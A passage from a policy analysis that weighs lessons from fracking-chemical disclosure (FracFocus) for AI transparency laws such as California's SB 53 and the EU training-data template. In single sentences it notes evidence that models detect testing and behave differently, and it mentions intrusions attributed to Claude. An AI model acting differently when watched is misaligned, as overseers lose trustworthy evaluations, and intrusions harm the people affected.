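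California would probably need a new law to lower the threshold. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The requirement doesn't cover the definition of "critical safety incident".

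## Which lessons carry over to AI, and which do not

Lawmakers revising the AI rules could apply some of FracFocus's lessons almost unchanged. Other lessons depend on facts about chemicals and wells that have no equivalent in AI. The table lists a verdict for each design feature, with a confidence rating based on how strong the fracking evidence is and how closely the AI case resembles the fracking case.

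| Feature | AI counterpart | Does the lesson carry over? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory filing that nobody checks | California's safety reports and training-data summaries | Yes | High |
| A new form as the cure for secrecy | The EU template | Mostly, though a form can help if it asks for new facts | Moderate |
| Proof and challenge of secrecy claims | Redactions under SB 53 | Yes for open claims, no for vague answers | Moderate |
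| Bulk download | Documents scattered across company websites | Yes | High |
| Standard identifiers | Names and versions of datasets and models | For datasets, but not for safety results | Moderate |
| A registry under public-records law | Company websites; confidential incident reports | Yes, with a delay for some incident reports | Moderate |
| An outcome measured independently | Outside tests and victims' own records | The principle does, but the method doesn't | High |

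### Checks and better forms

FracFocus received many more forms once filing became mandatory, but secrecy doesn't seem to have fallen, and most states had no routine way to catch errors. Konschnik argued in the Harvard Gazette's *Firms commonly withholding chemical reports on fracking* (2015) that companies won't make the effort to file complete forms if they think regulators don't take the forms seriously. California's SB 53 and AB 2013 have the same weakness, because companies publish their documents and no official routinely checks them against the companies' records.

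How disclosures are checked also matters. Wyoming had two employees reviewing each fracking report, according to Truthout's *Critics find gaps in state laws to disclose hydrofracking chemicals*. Yet when the news organization ProPublica picked three reports at random, all three appeared to leave out chemicals. A missing ingredient is hard to notice from the form alone. Reviewers can find more by questioning the underlying evidence. In May 2026, METR criticized Anthropic's use of a survey about how people used its models, partly because of the survey's sample size and question framing.

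The systems approach seemed to solve the secrecy problem when only a few volunteers used it, but its advantage disappeared after it became the default. The EU template is also a new form that companies can fill in badly, as Anthropic did when it wrote ".com" instead of listing domain names. But the systems approach mostly rearranged information, while the template covers facts that companies hadn't published, such as Anthropic's use of physical texts. The first European summaries also came mostly from small, open developers, so their grades were a poor guide to how the largest companies would answer.

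*The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency*, by Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, recommends that AI documentation be comparable, legible, actionable and robust, meaning kept up to date. The systems approach's pooled chemical lists, for example, aren't actionable in an emergency. The paper calls for mandatory documentation but says that documentation isn't enough to hold companies accountable.

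### Making companies justify a secret

Secrecy claims almost disappeared in California once the law barred companies from treating a chemical's name as a trade secret. The evidence for Wyoming's method, in which companies justify each claim, is weaker. It isn't clear how many exemptions survived there, and the salt study found no significant difference between states with strict and lax rules on claims. The fracking evidence is therefore stronger for deciding in advance what companies must disclose than for judging claims one at a time.

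The closest match in AI is a redaction. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's safety framework, which lets the company redact or summarize its test results "to protect intellectual property or safety". SB 53 gives the public no way to contest a redaction in court, and Wyoming's procedure would fill that gap well.

Allowing challenges to secrecy claims would do little about training-data summaries. A company that writes "publicly available data" hasn't claimed a secret, so there is no claim to challenge. The law would first have to make companies say when they are withholding something.

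### Identifiers, downloads and public records

The bulk download let researchers study the whole industry instead of looking up one well at a time. A single downloadable file of summaries would be no harder to publish for AI. In 2024, NTIA suggested two federal databases as models: EDGAR, which holds companies' financial filings, and FAERS, which collects reports of harmful reactions to drugs.

Identifiers take more work, because outsiders often can't tell which model a product uses. *AI Data Transparency* (Worth, Snaith and colleagues, 2024) looked for public information about the data behind 54 AI systems involved in incidents between January 2022 and March 2024. It could not identify the model in 29 of them, many of which drove cars, recognized faces or recommended content. The other 25 scored an average of 2 out of 10 for disclosing facts about their data, and none had public information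 about licensing.

Worth and colleagues also discuss LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In 2023 researchers reported that it contained more than a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material. Poor documentation made it hard to identify which other models had used the dataset. A single search would have identified them if developers had listed the dataset under one identifier in a searchable registry.

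Even a good identifier like a CAS number does not always specify a single chemical. Open-FF gives the example of heavy aromatic naphtha, a petroleum solvent that has one CAS number although it is a mixture of many chemicals. Two safety data sheets suggest that naphthalene, which is toxic, makes up between 0 and 14% of it. Companies reported using 69.9 million pounds of the solvent, so it may have contained up to 9.8 million pounds of naphthalene, on top of the 12.6 million that companies reported by name. "Common Crawl" is a similar label. It covers a vast number of web pages that differ from one version to the next, so a registry would need the version as well as the name.

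An AI registry would also need to check what companies enter. Five fracking forms listed their proppant under the CAS number for estradiol, a human hormone. According to Open-FF, this was probably a prank.

Public-records law helped the groups that sued Wyoming, but the organizations running FracFocus considered themselves exempt from it. SkyTruth's founder, John Amos, complained that they also copyrighted the forms, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *White House nears decision shielding frack chem disclosure*. AI companies keep their documents on their own websites, and California exempts incident reports from records requests.

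A government registry open to records requests would improve on both. Confidence in this is only moderate because FracFocus released its data in 2015 though no public records law forced it to. Incident reports may also need a delay before release for security reasons.

### Nothing like salt in a stream

The best evidence that fracking disclosure worked came from water samples that agencies had been collecting for other purposes. AI has no equivalent source of data, because developers hold most of the evidence.

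There are some partial substitutes, though none would measure harm across society the way salt measures pollution in a stream. Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems before OpenAI said who was responsible. A government institute could run the same tests on each new model. Website owners could check a developer's list of scraped domains against their own server logs, at least for crawlers that identify themselves.

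The salt study also needed years of readings from before the laws. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so anyone who wants a baseline for it will have to build one from old records.

### How models differ from wells

Amounts of a chemical can be compared from one form to the next, but an AI safety score depends on how the test was run. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais et al., 2026) gives the example of a developer reporting that its model refuses 94% of harmful prompts. To interpret that figure, a reader needs the prompts, the rules for judging the answers and the exact version of the model, and developers often withhold the prompts. Two companies could both report 94% on tests of very different difficulty, so a registry that listed scores without methods would invite false comparisons. The paper also cites evidence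 that models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently, a problem that doesn't arise with chemicals.

Wells also have neighbors, and NRDC's *State Hydraulic Fracturing Disclosure Rules and Enforcement* explains that disclosure can help them trace the source of any contamination in their water. AI harms are often spread among people who don't know that a model was involved, and two victims hadn't noticed Claude's intrusions. Copyright owners are the closest equivalent to these neighbors, because an illustrator has a reason to search the training data and a particular work to search for. Public pressure is therefore likely to work better on training data than on safety tests.

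How companies respond to pressure also depends on who owns them. According to Bocconi University's account of research on fracking disclosures, publicly traded companies respond to it, while private ones need stronger incentives or direct regulation. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI may both sell shares to the public. If they do, they could become more responsive to pressure.

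Then there are the numbers. FracFocus holds more than 200,000 forms from hundreds of companies, while METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published such policies. With so few, an auditor could examine every one of them in depth, which no state could do for every well. But researchers would struggle to repeat the salt study's comparison of places with and without a law. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, name OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as developers that must follow both Californian and European rules, so there is hardly anyone left to compare them with. (AB 2013 reaches far more companies.)

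A fracking disclosure form describes a finished job, but a developer can change a model or its safeguards a week after publishing the system card. SB 53 requires a new report only when the developer substantially modifies the model, so a series of small updates could leave the card badly out of date. Each document should at least give the model's version and the date of the tests.

Companies also use some models for important work before releasing them to the public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes facts that companies should report about models they use internally, including for AI research. A rule that applies only at release would miss this internal use.

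### Who sees what the public doesn't

AI developers keep information secret both for security and to stop competitors from copying their work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. These reasons call for different treatment. A description of how to get around a safeguard is dangerous whoever publishes it, at least until someone fixes the weakness, while a commercial secret matters mainly to its owner. But a person who knew of the labs' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that the secrets labs most want to protect can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk.

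Tiered disclosure is meant to get around this overlap. Vishwarupe and colleagues designed a version for papers at NeurIPS, a major AI research conference, but a regulator could apply it to system cards:

| Tier | Who sees the evidence | What the developer may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone, in enough detail to rerun the test | Whatever the evidence supports |
| Controlled | Confidential reviewers; the public gets a summary, the reasons for redactions and a statement of what the reviewers covered | A strong claim, with qualifications |
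| Restricted | Nobody outside; the public learns why | Background only, and no claim that the model is safe enough to release |

The last row contains the most useful idea, because it attaches a consequence to secrecy. A company that wrote "proprietary" on a FracFocus form usually gave up nothing, whereas under this scheme a developer that let nobody check its evidence couldn't use that evidence to justify a release. Reviewers can also reject a developer's choice of tier, so a developer can't declare everything too dangerous to share.

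Other proposals differ on who the reviewers should be. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) would send key information to governments, other developers, and independent experts in universities and civil society. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) favors professional auditors with deep access, and defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. It argues that public transparency isn't enough, because many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points to international commitments that combine public reports with more detail for trusted parties, such as a developer's home government.

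All of these depend on evaluators being free to report what they find. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although both had publicly promised them independence. The labs also choose their evaluators. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) includes both companies' replies. OpenAI said it removes secret details but lets evaluators say when it has made large cuts. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports from new ones while they learn how its models work.

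A government reviewer isn't automatically better. *Five questions the US government should answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order under which developers give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. The order doesn't require the government to tell the public how it assesses the models, and the White House has kept the framework secret. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked for its release. Officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing center, which is supposed to be independent, were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (PBS News, 2026).

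Tiered disclosure only lets a few more people see secret information unless the public knows that something has been withheld, why, and who has seen it.

### A sample training-data record

A registry could build those facts into every entry. Suppose a developer trains a text model on five datasets and files this record:

| Source | Identifier | Size in tokens | License | Collected | Withheld? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
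| Common Crawl | Name of each version used | 4–8 trillion | Varies by page | 2019–2026 | No |
| Public code | Dataset name and version | 1–2 trillion | Open-source licenses | 2020–2025 | No |
| Users' chats | Registry number | 0.5–1 trillion | Terms of service | 2024–2026 | No |
| A collection of books | Registry number | 1–2 trillion | Commercial contract | 2025 | Yes: trade secret; an outside auditor has seen the full entry |
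| Examples of dangerous requests | Registry number | 1–2 billion | Owned by the developer | 2025–2026 | Yes: public safety; nobody outside has seen the full entry |

The developer doesn't say whose books it used or publish the dangerous requests, but each dataset has a permanent number. If either number appears in the next model's record, readers will know the developer used the same data again.

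Researchers could then calculate a withholding rate in the same three ways as for FracFocus. By filing, this record counts as one that withholds something. By entry, the rate is 2 out of 5, or 40%. By amount of data, it is a range, because the sizes are ranges:

- The withheld datasets contain about 1–2 trillion tokens and the others 5.5–11 trillion.
- The lowest possible share is 1 ÷ (1 + 11), or about 8%.
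- The highest is 2 ÷ (2 + 5.5), or about 27%.

This works only if the size ranges are narrow. All five datasets fall inside the EU template's middle range for text, 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. If the record used that range for each entry, the withheld share could be anything from under 0.01% to over 99.9%.

Each measure has a weakness. A developer could cut the share of entries withheld from 40% to 2% by listing Common Crawl as 96 separate versions, without revealing anything about the withheld datasets. The share withheld by amount is harder to manipulate this way, but it gives almost no weight to the dangerous requests, which make up at most 0.03% of the data and may matter most for safety. The last column allows a more specific count of the withheld entries that no outsider has checked, which is one in this case.

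An AI registry should also have a separate category for entries with neither a valid identifier nor a "withheld" flag. Many early FracFocus records had neither, and AI entries with phrases like "publicly available data" would have the same problem.

Counting flags cannot reveal a dataset that the developer leaves out. Open-FF calls such omissions "invisible holes." For example, some companies fracture wells with reused wastewater, which often contains benzene, a carcinogen. On 6,811 forms, companies listed this wastewater only as water. About 120 Texas forms from 2018 and 2019 did list benzene in it, and those forms account for 99% of all the benzene by weight in FracFocus. The companies that reported benzene therefore look like the worst polluters. To prevent similar omissions in AI, an auditor would have to compare the record with the developer's training logs.

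A law requiring this record would let developers withhold a source if they gave a reason, so it should be easier to defend against a claim like xAI's than a law requiring them to name every source.

### Does disclosure crowd out stronger rules?

Defenders of imperfect disclosure can point to the streams, which became less salty even though most forms hid at least one chemical. In its comments on a draft of California's AI policy report, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) argues that lawmakers need evidence to write rigorous rules, and that past experience suggests this evidence will arrive too slowly unless they act to bring it out. On this view, a law like SB 53 helps lawmakers write stricter ones later.

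Critics see disclosure as a substitute for stronger rules. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* says that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". The bill that California's governor vetoed a year earlier would have prohibited some deployments, required audits and created a dedicated board. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* supports disclosure but acknowledges that developers could treat its proposals as a ceiling. Wiseman had a similar concern about FracFocus, and urged agencies to assess the risks themselves before adopting an industry's incomplete solution.

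The fracking record gives the critics limited support. In a survey of disclosure laws, McFeeley (2014) notes that states also adopted a wide variety of fracking rules unrelated to disclosure. Several states in the salt study introduced both kinds of rules together. FracFocus gave opponents of federal regulation a useful argument, but Congress had exempted most fracking years earlier and had already let the first FRAC Act die. California's veto of the stricter AI bill likewise came before SB 53, so disclosure didn't displace that bill, though it could still make legislators less willing to try again.

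Disclosure can also be a basis for regulation. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wants the federal government to hold each developer's published safety framework to minimum standards. A company would still write its own framework, but a weak one would no longer satisfy the law.

How well the fracking lesson carries over to AI depends largely on why fracking companies became more careful. Disclosure could work without any prospect of tougher rules if the companies feared bad publicity, but if they feared regulation, a disclosure law presented as the last rule they would face would remove the threat that made it work. The salt study can't separate these explanations, though local publicity doesn't seem to fully explain the change. AI developers have fewer neighbors watching them, so the threat of regulation probably matters more for them than it did for the drillers.
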